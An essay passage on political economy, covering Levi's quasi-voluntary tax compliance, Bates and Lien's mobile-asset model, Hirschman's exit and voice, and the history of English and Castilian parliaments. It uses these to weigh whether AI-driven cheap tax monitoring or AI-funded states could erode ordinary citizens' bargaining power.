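Taxpayers can refuse too, though usually more quietly than soldiers. They hide income, understate the value of a house or ignore the bill. A government that has to catch all of them will spend much of what it collects on enforcement. Levi starts from this cost in *Of Rule and Revenue*. She argues that rulers do best when most people pay without coercion, and that people who pay this way expect something in return.

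### What limits a ruler's revenue

The predatory rulers in Levi's theory have limited bargaining power because other people control wealth, weapons or political support that the rulers need. Rulers also face the transaction costs of negotiating a tax, finding out what people owe, supervising the collectors and punishing those who don't pay. The last limit is the ruler's discount rate, meaning how much less he values money next year than money today. A ruler who may soon lose power has a high discount rate, so he will take what he can now even if that ruins farmers who would have paid taxes for decades.

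Republican Rome, one of Levi's cases, illustrates all these limits. Roman citizens had considerable bargaining power because they made up the legions and elected the magistrates. They paid a property tax, the *tributum*, mainly in wartime. In 167 BC, after victory over Macedonia had filled the treasury, the Senate stopped collecting it, but people in the provinces, who had no vote, went on paying taxes.

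Transaction costs help to explain how Rome taxed its provinces. Rome had very few officials, so in some provinces it auctioned the right to collect taxes to private companies. A company promised the treasury a fixed sum and kept whatever it collected beyond that. This saved the Senate the work of assessing farmers in Asia Minor. But the contracts usually lasted five years, and a governor often stayed for only one or two, so neither the company nor the governor lost much by leaving a province poorer. Augustus had defeated his last serious rival and hoped to leave power to an heir, so he could wait longer for revenue (in Levi's terms, he had a lower discount rate). He took censuses in the provinces and relied much less on the companies for the main taxes on land and people.

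The end of the *tributum* is relevant to the AI argument because Rome stopped taxing its citizens once it had found other income. The citizens kept their elections for more than a century afterwards, but Rome still needed them as soldiers, so the case can't show what happens to people who supply neither money nor military service.

### Paying on condition that others pay

A tax is cheapest to collect when people choose to pay it. Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance. It is only quasi-voluntary because the law requires people to pay and the state punishes those it catches not paying.

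A taxpayer pays willingly only if she believes that the ruler will keep his side of the bargain, for instance by spending a war tax on the war, and that most other people will pay too. One household's tax makes almost no difference to whether the country has an army or a road, so an honest taxpayer among cheats bears the cost and gets very little. Punishment supports the second belief because fines deter potential cheats and reassure people who are willing to pay but don't want to be taken advantage of. The state can then leave most people alone, provided it visibly pursues cheats.

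Australia in the 1970s, another of Levi's cases, shows how this consent can break down. Promoters sold schemes for escaping company tax. In the best known, a company's owners stripped it of assets before the tax fell due, so that it had nothing left to pay with. Wage earners, whose employers deducted tax from their pay, could see others escaping it. Parliament made such schemes a crime in 1980 and in 1982 passed a law to recover the unpaid tax.

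Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, adds fair procedures to the conditions and separates trust from legitimacy. People who consider a government neither trustworthy nor legitimate comply only under coercion. People who find it trustworthy comply if they expect it to make free-riders pay too. If they also accept its justification for holding power, they comply without coercion or assurance that others will comply. She admits that these distinctions would be extremely difficult to test directly.

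Levi had already applied the theory to soldiers in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), a study of six countries' wars. She calls volunteering a form of "contingent consent" because people's willingness to do it depends on how the government has treated them. English-speaking Canadians volunteered in large numbers in the world wars, but French speakers mostly resisted. Levi explains that French speakers thought the federal government had broken its promises of bilingual education, and feared getting orders in a language some of them didn't speak. They also believed that the constitution allowed conscription only if an enemy invaded Canada.

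The government introduced conscription in 1917 anyway and won an election that year with little support in Quebec. In Australia, the government put conscription to a popular vote in 1916 and again in 1917, and voters rejected it both times. A group that withholds its consent can make a policy harder to carry out. Whether it can stop the policy depends on how much the government needs that particular group and whether the group has allies.

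### What consent is worth to a ruler

An example shows how monitoring affects the bargain. Suppose taxpayers owe a ruler 100 and he can collect 90 in two ways. He can make a concession, such as building roads he doesn't care about, at a cost of 15. Most people then pay willingly, so he needs only light enforcement. Or he can concede nothing and inspect everyone. The last two rows of the table show the same choice after technology has made monitoring cheap.

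| Monitoring | Ruler's choice | Tax collected | Enforcement | Concession | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | Concede | 90 | 5 | 15 | 70 |
| Costly | Coerce | 90 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Cheap | Concede | 90 | 1 | 15 | 74 |
| Cheap | Coerce | 90 | 10 | 0 | 80 |

The ruler concedes when monitoring is costly but not when it is cheap. Let *E* be the cost of collecting the tax without consent and *e* the cost of collecting it with consent. If both methods bring in the same revenue, a self-interested ruler will concede at most *E* − *e*, the amount that consent saves him. In the example, cheaper monitoring reduces this amount from 35 to 9, so a concession that costs 15 is no longer worth making.

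The ruler's discount rate also matters, because he could promise the roads, collect the tax and then not build them. When monitoring is costly, breaking the promise would gain him 15 this year but lose him 20 in every later year if taxpayers never trusted him again. A ruler with only a year left in power would cheat, while one who expected to rule indefinitely would keep his word unless he valued next year's money at less than about 43 per cent of this year's. When monitoring is cheap, he loses no money by losing the taxpayers' trust, so even a very patient ruler has no reason to keep the promise.

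Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that is funded by AI profits and no longer needs its taxpayers' money. In this example, taxpayers still supply all of the ruler's revenue, but they lose their leverage because he no longer needs their consent to collect it. AI could therefore weaken taxpayers well before it replaced them as a source of revenue, and the share of revenue that comes from ordinary people would be a poor guide to their influence.

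The example leaves out that taxpayers can choose to work less, which software that finds income can't prevent. If they did so once the concession had gone, and the ruler could collect only 78, he would keep 68, less than he would with the concession. Some owners can also leave the country. If AI did most of the economy's work, the threat to work less would weaken, but until then that threat gives even a closely monitored population some bargaining power.

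### Danish taxpayers and third-party reports

Much of this monitoring already happens without AI. Employers and banks in rich countries tell the tax authority what they have paid people, so a wage earner who reports a lower figure is easy to catch. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured the effect with the help of the Danish tax authority. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

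People evaded tax on about 0.3 per cent of the income that third parties had reported and roughly 40 per cent of the income that no third party had reported. Earlier audits and the threatening letters made people declare more of their self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, where there was hardly any evasion to stop. Because third parties report most Danish income, the overall evasion rate was modest.

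The experiment suggests that Danes have little opportunity to cheat on most of their income, so their low rate of evasion may not be due to their well-known trust in government. This makes it harder to treat a high rate of payment as a measure of consent. The finding doesn't refute Levi, since Danish voters may accept thorough reporting because they trust the state with the money, a possibility the experiment didn't test.

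Denmark also counts against the pessimistic reading of the example. The United States began withholding tax from wages in 1943, Britain in 1944 and Denmark in 1970. Since then, most wage earners in these countries have had little chance to hold back their income tax, yet their governments greatly expanded public pensions and health care in the following decades. Wage earners still had votes and unions, and their employers still needed them. So the power to evade a tax can't have been the main reason these governments were responsive, although it may matter more where people have little else to bargain with.

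### Do people pay more when services improve?

Levi's theory also implies that a government can raise more tax by keeping its promises. Several experiments have tested this with property taxes, mostly in cities where many owners don't pay. Brockmeyer, Garfias and Suárez Serrato (2024), in *The Fiscal Contract up Close*, studied a Mexican programme called Hábitat, which built water pipes, sewers, pavements and community centres in poor neighbourhoods between 2009 and 2011. In Mexico City, a lottery assigned 12 of 20 neighbourhoods to receive the investment, which came to $141 per property, or 3.7 times the average annual property tax payment. Residents noticed the programme and came to trust officials more, and land values rose in the national evaluation, but residents did not pay noticeably more tax.

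Brockmeyer and colleagues also sent letters that stated how much owners owed and warned of sanctions. The letters raised the share of the tax bill that people paid by 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points. One version added that property taxes pay for local services, but it worked no better in neighbourhoods with new infrastructure than elsewhere. The researchers conclude that the people who weren't paying were not the kind who return a favour from the government.

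The result was different in Acayucan, a smaller Mexican city, where the local government almost never pursued unpaid property tax. Fernández, Gonzalez-Navarro and Quintana-Domeque (2025), in *Local Public Goods and Property Tax Compliance*, used a lottery that chose 28 of 56 street projects for paving. Owners on the chosen streets became 3.2 percentage points more likely to pay. The paving didn't always follow the lottery result, and after adjusting for this, the estimated effect of having the street paved was 4.8 points. People who passed new paving on their way to the city centre also paid a little more, and those who had been dissatisfied with the local government became less so. Because many more people passed the new streets than lived on them, Fernández and colleagues estimate that the extra tax from passers-by was four times the extra tax from owners on those streets.

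These two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Mexico City study could reliably detect only an effect of 4.2 points or more and could have missed one the size of Acayucan's. More strikingly, the effects reported in Acayucan imply that around 87 per cent of the owners studied were already paying, with almost no enforcement. They did have a practical reason to pay, since an owner must settle several years of arrears before selling a property. But Acayucan is closer to Levi's quasi-voluntary compliance than anything the Danish audits found.

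Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In *Fiscal Exchange and Tax Compliance*, Montenbruck (2023) gave information about public services to a random subset of 5,494 owners and tenants in Freetown, Sierra Leone, and their property tax payments rose by 20 per cent on average. *Tax Compliance and Enforcement in the Pampas* (2017) found that a message about fines raised compliance in Argentina by more than 4 percentage points, while messages about fairness and equity had no average effect. In *Rebuilding the Social Compact*, Khan, Khwaja and colleagues report that a Pakistani programme provided the services residents had asked for, but many residents didn't realise they had received anything extra, and the effect on tax payments was muted.

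Better services don't reliably win a government more trust either. Levi cites research finding that people's expectations explained their judgments of public services better than the actual quality of those services did. Badly served rural people often trusted their government more than people with fairly decent services. The experiments also test whether concessions make people pay, whereas the AI argument depends on governments making concessions because people might not pay. Threatening fines usually costs much less than building a sewer, so if services raise payments by only three or four points, a government interested only in revenue has a weak reason to provide them, even before AI makes enforcement cheaper.

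### Tax authorities with fewer people and more software

New monitoring has the most to add for the kind of income that Danes reported themselves. Since April 2026, Britain has required self-employed people and landlords with a turnover above £50,000 to keep digital records and send the tax authority quarterly updates. In January 2026, Britain and the European Union began requiring cryptocurrency exchanges to collect customer information for tax purposes. Neither rule depends on AI, but both produce data that AI systems can search for inconsistencies. The British authority also confirmed in August 2025 that it uses AI to examine suspects' social media posts in criminal investigations.

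The United States cut the staff of its Internal Revenue Service (IRS) by about a quarter in the first half of 2025. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that May that better technology and the AI boom would help keep collections strong. Little independent evidence exists so far on whether AI can make up for the missing staff. If it can, the government will depend less on both tax officials and willing taxpayers.

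Automated enforcement can also go wrong. The Dutch tax authority, which also paid out childcare benefits, used a risk-scoring algorithm to select claims for checks and wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, as fraudsters. The cabinet resigned over this in January 2021. The parents could not have withheld enough tax to matter to the state. Journalists, lawyers and a few persistent members of parliament got them a response, and all of these depended on institutions the state had not dismantled.

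### Taxing the powerful

Cheap monitoring might help ordinary people, because the rich have the most to hide. The economists Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman used leaked bank records to estimate that the richest 0.01 per cent of Scandinavian households evaded about a quarter of the tax they owed, far more than the population as a whole. In the numerical example, taxpayers' leverage comes from the amount that their consent saves the ruler. This amount is already small for wage earners but may still be large for someone with a dozen companies in four countries. Better monitoring would then reduce the leverage of the rich more than anyone else's, and a government that could tax them without their cooperation would have less reason to do them favours.

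This is a good objection to any simple claim that surveillance of taxpayers hurts the weak most. But a government still has to choose whom to monitor. In 2023 the IRS announced that it would use AI to help select 75 of the largest American partnerships for audit, with average assets of more than $10 billion each. People have to carry out those audits, and the cuts of 2025 removed more than a quarter of the agency's revenue agents, who handle complicated returns. In 2019 the agency told Congress that it audited many poor families because it could do so cheaply by post, whereas audits of the rich took experienced staff. AI may narrow this gap, but rich taxpayers can also use it to design arrangements that are harder to untangle or entirely legal.

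Firms with few employees might also be harder to monitor. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, three of the economists behind the Danish experiment, have argued elsewhere that large firms report honestly partly because many employees see the books and any of them could expose a fraud. A company that ran on AI systems would have fewer potential informers, unless the tax authority could inspect the systems' records.

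A government that taxes the powerful may still not answer to anyone else. In 2003 the Russian authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, who had been funding opposition parties. They then pursued his oil company, Yukos, for billions of dollars in back taxes, and a state-owned company ended up with most of its assets. The case gave other rich Russians a strong reason to stay out of politics. It increased the state's revenue and removed a rival source of power, but ordinary Russians gained no say over how the government spent the money.

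## Mobile assets as bargaining power: the Bates and Lien model

A tax authority that knows what people own may still be unable to tax it if the owners can move it abroad. Bates and Lien built their theory of representative government on this threat. Their model starts with a government that needs more revenue and citizens who own different kinds of property. Merchants can move their money and goods elsewhere, but landowners cannot move their land. Bates and Lien wanted to predict who would pay the new tax and who would gain control over policy. They had the rise of European parliaments in mind, but they also applied the model to city politics and developing countries.

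### The ruler's problem

The ruler in the model wants revenue. His revenue from an asset is the tax rate multiplied by the tax base, and the base shrinks as the rate rises because owners hide the asset, use it less or take it away. The elasticity of the base is the percentage by which it shrinks when the tax rate rises by 1 per cent. Owners also care about policy, so a merchant whose taxes are low may still leave if a war closes his trade routes. To keep the merchant's money in the country, the ruler can cut the tax or change the policy.

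Suppose there are two groups of owners with tax bases *B*₁ and *B*₂, and the ruler taxes them at rates *t*₁ and *t*₂. One policy, *p*, applies to both. In a bare version of the argument, his revenue is

*R* = *t*₁*B*₁(*t*₁, *p*) + *t*₂*B*₂(*t*₂, *p*)

If the groups disagree about policy, the ruler moves it towards one group as long as he gains more revenue from that group than he loses from the other. A group's influence on policy therefore depends on how much of its property would come or go in response, and on how heavily he taxes that property. A group whose property would stay regardless of policy has no influence, even if it is rich.

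Unlike the soldiers in Petrograd, owners of mobile assets don't have to organise. Each one moves his property when it suits him, and the ruler sees the tax base shrink. This pressure doesn't depend on a parliament, so the model explains responsiveness to these owners better than it explains representation.

### An illustration with two assets

The following example is not Bates and Lien's own. An asset has a tax base of 100(1 − *e*(*t* + *d*)), where *t* is the tax rate, *d* is the distance between the ruler's policy and the one the owners want, and *e* is the asset's mobility. A fairly captive asset has *e* = 0.5 and a mobile one has *e* = 2. If the tax rate is 20 per cent and the policy is the one the owners want (*d* = 0), raising the rate by 1 per cent, to 20.2 per cent, shrinks the captive base by about 0.1 per cent and the mobile base by about 0.7 per cent.

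The table shows what the ruler gains by giving each group the policy it wants, which means moving *d* from 0.2 to 0.

| Tax rate | Asset | Revenue at *d* = 0.2 | Revenue at *d* = 0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 20% | Captive | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| Fixed at 20% | Mobile | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Whatever raises most | Captive | 40.5 | 50 | 9.5 |
| Whatever raises most | Mobile | 4.5 | 12.5 | 8 |
| Whatever raises most, up to 50% | Captive | 32.5 | 37.5 | 5 |
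| Whatever raises most, up to 50% | Mobile | 4.5 | 12.5 | 8 |

With a fixed tax rate, the ruler gains four times as much by pleasing the owners of the mobile asset as by pleasing the owners of the captive one. But if he can reset the rate each time, he gains more by pleasing the owners of the captive asset. He taxes that asset at 90 per cent before the concession and 100 per cent after it, so he collects nearly everything the concession adds to the base. He can tax the mobile asset at only 15 per cent before and 25 per cent after, so its owners keep most of any growth.

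*How High Might the Revenue-maximizing Tax Rate Be?* (Usher, 2014) disputes the common belief that revenue must peak well below the 100 per cent rate in the example. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a ruler who takes a larger share of his subjects' income has more reason to want that income to grow. Such a ruler looks after captive owners' productivity but leaves them little of what they produce.

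So mobility gives owners more influence over policy only if something stops the ruler from taxing captive assets very heavily. In the example, any limit below 80 per cent is enough to give the mobile owners the greater influence. Most rulers have probably faced such a limit. A farmer who loses nine-tenths of his harvest has no seed for next year, and he may revolt before giving it up. The result also assumes that the mobile owners have somewhere better to go, that the ruler cannot stop them from leaving, and that he cares about revenue he would lose after they left.

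Bates and Lien say only that mobile owners "may" get a better bargain, which can include a lower tax as well as a better policy. The mobile owners in the example pay at most 25 per cent, so they can do well even when the ruler gains less from giving them the policy they want.

### Paying without gaining influence

Now suppose the two groups want policies that are 0.2 apart, and the ruler can't tax anyone at more than 50 per cent. If he sides with the mobile owners, he collects 12.5 from them and 32.5 from the captive owners, or 45 in total. If he sides with the captive owners, he collects only 42. So he adopts the policy the mobile owners want, even though the captive owners pay 72 per cent of the revenue.

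Bates and Lien's government wants money and taxes people more heavily when they can't escape, but a government trying to limit the harm done by taxes has a reason to do the same. In the 1920s, the economist Frank Ramsey worked out how a government could raise a given sum while disturbing people's choices as little as possible. *In Praise of Frank Ramsey* sets out his rule that taxes should be higher where demand or supply responds less to price. A tax on something whose supply doesn't respond at all causes no distortion, so in the simplest case that tax should raise all the revenue.

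Most wage earners can't easily move to another country, so under the model they have little influence even in an economy without AI. Neither the power to leave nor the power to evade tax can explain why rich democracies built welfare states for wage earners, so their votes and unions probably mattered more.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's terms help to separate these kinds of influence. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes between leaving an organisation (exit) and staying to complain (voice). *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978) applies the distinction to governments, starting with small societies in which exit is easy. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families unhappy with a chief left to join another band. Hirschman thinks that habitual exit of this kind helped to prevent large states from forming and left people with little reason to develop ways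 of settling disputes by argument.

As trade and finance grew in eighteenth-century Europe, the wealthy became more able to leave a country and take their wealth with them. The French philosopher Montesquieu observed that the new movable wealth, which included money, notes, bills of exchange, company stocks, ships and merchandise, could pass from one country to another. Adam Smith called the owner of such wealth "a citizen of the world", who would leave a country that inquired too closely into his fortune in order to tax it. Hirschman notes that both men welcomed this as a restraint on arbitrary rule. Hirschman himself was less enthusiastic about capital flight in his own time, because the rich could use it to block taxes and social reforms that most people wanted.

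Hirschman thought that people who couldn't leave would use voice more. Bates and Lien asked why a government would listen to them. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) take up this question in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* with a game between a government and a citizen. The government has taken something worth 1 from her. She can leave, accept the loss or protest at some cost. If she protests, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides whether to leave or stay.

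Suppose her continued cooperation is worth 3 to the government, leaving is worth 0.4 to her, and protesting lowers her payoff by 0.2 (the numbers are again illustrative). If the government ignores her protest, she leaves, and it is left with only the 1 it took. If it gives in, it keeps cooperation worth 3. So she protests and it gives in.

Clark and colleagues conclude that a government responds to a citizen only when it depends on her and she can credibly threaten to leave. If leaving were worth nothing to her, the government could ignore her and keep both the 1 it took and her cooperation. If her cooperation were worth only 0.5, the government would rather keep the 1 and let her go, so she would leave without protesting. If AI did her work, the government would no longer depend on her, so her ability to leave would no longer help her bargain, though it might still help her escape.

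Bates and Lien use "exit" broadly, to include working less, moving savings and voting against the government. This makes the theory easier to reconcile with the welfare state. A wage earner who can't take her job abroad can still vote for the opposition, and a government that needs her vote depends on her even if it doesn't need her taxes. AI would not directly weaken that threat as long as elections still decided who governed.

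The game also leaves out the power of protests that continue until the government gives in. Clark and colleagues assume that a protest has already done its harm when the government decides how to respond, so the harm doesn't affect the government's choice. But during a general strike, the government can end the harm by conceding. People with nowhere to go may be the most willing to hold out. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reply to the article, argues that citizens have power when leaving is easy and when it is hard, but have less in between.

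A ruler can respond to the threat of exit by blocking it. Hirschman notes that unoccupied land could produce stateless societies, but that other scholars had linked it to slavery, since a lord whose workers can easily leave has a strong reason to force them to stay. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and the government, which badly needed their labour, built the Berlin Wall to stop the departures.

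Blocking the exit of capital is usually harder, since one country's controls don't stop another from offering low taxes. According to OECD figures, the average statutory tax rate on company profits fell from 28 per cent in 2000 to about 21 per cent in the early 2020s. This is roughly what Bates and Lien's theory would predict as companies found it easier to move their profits, although governments also cut these taxes for other reasons. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15 per cent for large multinationals. In January 2026, after pressure from the American government, they agreed to exempt American-based groups from the main parts of the scheme. These companies gained relief through the power of their home state, without having to move.

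### Mobile capital and democracy

In Bates and Lien's model, owners of mobile assets influence a ruler. In *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), the political scientist Carles Boix asked how mobility affects whether the rich will let the poor vote. In his theory, the rich can either pay to repress the poor or accept democracy and the taxes that a poorer majority will choose. They are more likely to accept democracy if their wealth is mobile, or if the country is fairly equal, since the majority then has less to gain from taxing them.

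Suppose repression would cost the rich 25 per cent of their income. If they owned land, a democratic majority might tax them at 40 per cent, so they would choose repression. If they owned capital they could move abroad, the majority might stop at 15 per cent for fear of losing it, and the rich could accept democracy. In this example, mobility helps the poor get the vote only because it limits how much they can then tax the rich.

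John Freeman and Dennis Quinn provide some support for the model in *The Economic Origins of Democracy Reconsidered* (2012). They compared autocracies since the Second World War and found that unequal ones were more likely to become democracies if their financial markets were open to the rest of the world. They argue that elites who had spread their wealth across several countries had less to lose from democracy at home. But countries don't open their markets at random, and the reforms that open an economy may also make an autocracy easier to challenge.

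Silve (2015), in *Democratic spillovers*, argues that mobility can have the opposite effect. He begins by comparing seventeenth-century England with Latin America in the second half of the twentieth century. Capital became more mobile in both places, and its owners got lower taxes and better protection for their property. But Parliament gained power in England, while similar attempts often failed in Latin America, a difference he sets out to explain.

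Building on work by the political scientist James Mahon, he argues that it depends on whom an assembly would represent. Early representative bodies in Europe reflected the distribution of wealth, so owners of mobile assets could expect a strong voice in them. A democratic assembly in Latin America would have represented many people with little property, so owners there didn't trust it and preferred informal ties with the government.

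In Silve's model, an elite sets the level of taxes, which include bribes and other hidden costs of doing business, and its members share the proceeds. Joining the elite costs a fixed sum that people can't borrow, so only those who inherit enough can join. If ordinary people can take their labour abroad, the elite has to take less from them, and more families can eventually afford to enter politics. If only the elite can move its wealth, it can keep its fortune somewhere safe and tax everyone else more heavily. The damage to the local economy then hurts the elite less, and its hold on power becomes stronger.

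In the model, the banks and courts of well-governed countries also keep the stolen money safe. Silve suggests that these countries can therefore help keep bad governments in power, even if they never interfere abroad.

Silve's paper is mainly theoretical and compares England with Latin America only briefly, but there is independent evidence that unaccountable elites move money abroad. Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and two colleagues reported in 2017 that when oil income rose in countries with weak checks on the ruler, deposits in tax havens rose too. They estimated that about 15 per cent of the windfall in autocracies ended up in secret accounts, and they found no such effect where institutions were strong. This fits Silve's account of where elites put their money, but it doesn't show that having a safe place for it abroad made them govern worse.

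In both Silve's and Boix's theories, the rich use mobility to protect themselves from what happens at home, so the two disagree less than it first seems. Boix thinks mobility makes the rich less afraid of losing power, while Silve thinks it makes them less afraid of what their own misrule does to the country. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of their income comes from controlling the government. A banker can still earn from his fortune after moving it abroad, but a minister who lives on bribes has to stay in office to collect them.

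### The obsolescing bargain

An asset can also lose its mobility once the investment is made. A mining company that hasn't chosen a site can make several governments compete for its investment, but it can't move a mine it has already dug. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, in which the terms that attracted an investor become obsolete after the investor has spent the money. Ge (2020), in *Curses or Blessings*, quotes a blunt version by the economist Richard Caves, in which a government acting in the national interest seizes the property without compensation as soon as the company has sunk its investment.

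Chile lowered its taxes on the large copper companies in 1955 to attract investment. In 1971 its Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the big mines. President Salvador Allende then deducted what he considered excess profits from earlier years from the companies' compensation, which left the American companies Anaconda and Kennecott with nothing for their main mines.

The political scientist Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that manufacturers in developing countries didn't generally lose bargaining power over time the way mining and oil companies did. A factory may need new technology from its parent company every few years, or depend on that company to sell its products abroad. A government that seized the factory would lose much of what made it valuable. This may also apply to data centres, which can't move but need new chips and software.

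Ge goes further and argues that immobile assets can help a firm. Suppose a city can offer one tax break, either to a steelmaker with a large mill or to a software firm in a rented office. The city wants jobs, which it gets only if the firm stays. The software firm can promise to stay, but it may get a better offer elsewhere next year. The steelmaker's promise is easier to believe because its mill is hard to move. Ge calls the software firm's difficulty the inverse credible commitment problem, since the usual problem is that investors can't trust the government.

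The argument can apply even to a government that only wants revenue, if it faces strong competition for investment. Such a government lowers a firm's tax to keep the firm, so it has no reason to lower it for one that will probably leave anyway. It raises more revenue by taxing that firm heavily while it can. When there is little competition, firms are less likely to leave, and the government exploits the immobile ones, as the older theory predicts.

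To test this, Ge used a change in Chinese tax law. Before 2008, foreign firms in China had various tax rebates and exemptions. From 1 January 2008, a new law set a single income tax rate of 25 per cent for foreign and domestic firms. It was unclear at first which foreign firms could keep their old benefits, so local governments could break earlier agreements with less risk. Ge compared how the treatment of more and less mobile foreign firms changed after the law took effect. Ge found that firms with less mobile assets were less likely to be targeted by predatory local governments, although they should have suffered most if mobility protected firms.

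This is good evidence against the rule that more mobility always means better treatment, especially since the Chinese government faces few legal constraints. But mobility was not randomly assigned, and a firm with a large plant may also have more employees or closer ties to local officials. Local officials have also had strong career reasons to deliver economic growth, so they may have placed more value on a firm staying than a government interested only in revenue would.

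## Taxation and parliaments in medieval and early modern Europe

Bates and Lien, like many others, think early European rulers gave up some influence in return for taxes. If so, parliaments should have gained power when rulers badly needed money that other people controlled, and lost it when rulers found money elsewhere. England, Castile and France all had parliaments by the early fourteenth century, but only England's still met regularly in the eighteenth.

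### Who sat in a medieval parliament

European kings had long summoned nobles and bishops to give advice. *The rise and decline of European parliaments, 1188–1789* (Van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker, 2012) counts an assembly as a parliament only if towns sent representatives too and it had lasting rights, usually over taxes and laws. The first parliament by this definition met in León, in northern Spain, in 1188. The new king, Alfonso IX, promised to respect people's property and not to make war or peace without the counsel of bishops, nobles and "good men".

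An early deal in León fits the fiscal account well. The king had the right to debase the coinage by putting less silver in each coin and keeping the difference, which worked as a hidden tax. The towns paid him not to do this for seven years. When the agreement expired, he had to call their representatives again if he wanted another payment.

The practice spread north and east over the next three centuries. Most parliaments had members from the clergy, the nobility and the towns, but only a few, such as Sweden's, included peasants. Town deputies usually came from the richer families. From 1430, a man in England needed freehold land worth 40 shillings a year to vote for his county's members. In Castile and León, 130 towns sent deputies in 1295, but by the sixteenth century only 18 cities had that right.

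Peasants paid much of the tax that these assemblies granted. Some of the people who consented to it, including the Brandenburg nobles who voted money to their elector in 1653, paid little or nothing themselves. So even if the fiscal account is right about where parliaments came from, it shows at most that rulers consulted people who could obstruct a tax, not that paying taxes won ordinary people a say.

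### England from 1297 to 1688

In 1297 Edward I was at war with France and had imposed several taxes, including a heavy one on wool. He also demanded military service abroad, and his leading earls refused to go. His government responded by confirming Magna Carta, which King John had granted in 1215, and promising to take such taxes in future only with "common assent". This looks like a ruler giving up power because he needed money and men.

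In *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, Boucoyannis (2015) argues that the promise was worth very little. Edward was soon in conflict with his barons over it again, and he brought back the wool tax in 1303. The dispute over the tax lasted another forty years, and in that time Parliament stopped demanding its abolition and settled for being asked for its consent. By 1400 Parliament had requested forty confirmations of Magna Carta. Boucoyannis concludes that the Commons, the representatives of counties and towns, exchanged taxes for promises that kings kept breaking.

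The Commons were also slow to become a regular part of Parliament. They attended only 6 of the 50 parliaments between 1258 and 1286, 13 of 34 between 1290 and 1310, 17 of 19 between 1311 and 1327, and all of them after that. But once Parliament's consent to taxes was well established, kings found it hard to wage war without that consent. Charles I asked Parliament for war money five times between 1625 and 1629 and got it only twice. He then ruled without Parliament for eleven years, using sources of money such as ship money, a levy for the navy. A war with the Scots forced him to recall Parliament in 1640, and civil war between him and Parliament began in 1642.

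The reign of his son James II is a better test of the fiscal account, because James briefly had enough money. In 1685 Parliament granted him the customs and other ordinary revenues for life, as was customary. Trade was booming, so these taxes brought in far more than members had expected, and James used the money to build up an army of about 40,000. When members complained, he suspended the session, and Parliament never met again in his reign.

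Parliament couldn't recover its position by refusing taxes, since it had already granted them. James lost his throne because William of Orange, the Dutch leader, invaded in 1688 with the support of prominent English politicians, and much of James's army deserted or would not fight. Afterwards, Parliament granted customs revenue only for short periods, and William's long war with France required much more money than James had ever had. Parliament has met every year since 1689.

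In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the best-known account of what changed, Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that kings before 1688 could not make believable promises to lenders. Charles II stopped repaying his bankers in 1672, and nobody could make him pay. Once Parliament controlled taxes and could check how the government spent them, lenders could expect repayment, because many people in Parliament's circle had lent money themselves. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest rates on it fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to about 3 per cent in the 1730s.

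Several economic historians doubt that the revolution had such a large effect. Gregory Clark found no break around 1688 in the returns on farmland and other private assets, which he traced from the sixteenth century onwards. If property had been insecure before the revolution, investors would have wanted a higher return for holding it, and the return should have fallen afterwards. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688, and moved mostly with wars. Stasavage, one of the political scientists behind the research on mass armies, argues that lenders' confidence also depended on which party was in power, and was higher under the Whigs, whose supporters included many of the government's creditors.

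These criticisms are mostly about credit and growth, and they do not undermine the political point that the Crown became more dependent on Parliament after 1688. However, Parliament was by then about four hundred years old, so its victory over James can help explain why it survived, but not why England had a parliament.

### Castile and American silver

The Cortes, the Castilian parliament, was strong around 1500, and kings needed its consent for extra taxes. In 1520 many cities revolted against Charles V, partly over a tax he had pressed the Cortes to grant. He defeated them the next year. In 1538 he asked the nobles to accept a tax on food that they too would have to pay. They refused, and he stopped summoning them. From then on, only city deputies met to discuss taxes.

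The Crown then gained a new source of income from the silver mines of Mexico and Peru. It usually took a fifth of what they produced, and by the 1590s American treasure made up roughly a fifth to a quarter of its revenue. Bankers also lent against the silver expected on the next fleet, so the king had money to spend well before the silver arrived.

In *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain* (2008), the economic historians Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth argue that silver did lasting damage to Castile's institutions, and they compare Castile to modern states that depend on natural resources. A king with silver could fight expensive wars without making the concessions a poorer king would have had to make. In related work they reconstructed the Crown's revenue, spending and debts between 1566 and 1596 and found that Philip II could afford what he borrowed, despite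 his defaults. This supports their view that silver sustained an ambitious foreign policy, but the accounts can't show what the Cortes would have won without silver.

The timing is a problem for their argument. Charles had beaten the cities and dismissed the nobles before much silver arrived. When silver income was near its height, the Cortes seems to have become more powerful. In the 1570s Philip II tried to triple the main sales tax, and the cities' resistance made him give back part of the increase. In 1590, after the loss of the Armada, he needed the Cortes to approve a new tax on food and drink, the *millones*. The cities attached conditions to the grant, and the Cortes and the city councils administered the tax. Some councillors profited from collecting it and did not pay it themselves.

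If American silver ruined the Cortes, it did so very slowly. The Cortes last met to grant taxes in the 1660s, when the Crown was getting much less from America than in the 1590s. António Henriques and Nuno Palma compared England, Castile and Portugal between 1385 and 1800, looking at parliamentary meetings, extraordinary taxes, debasement of the coinage and interest on public debt. They found no sign that institutions in Spain and Portugal were worse than England's before the English Civil War.

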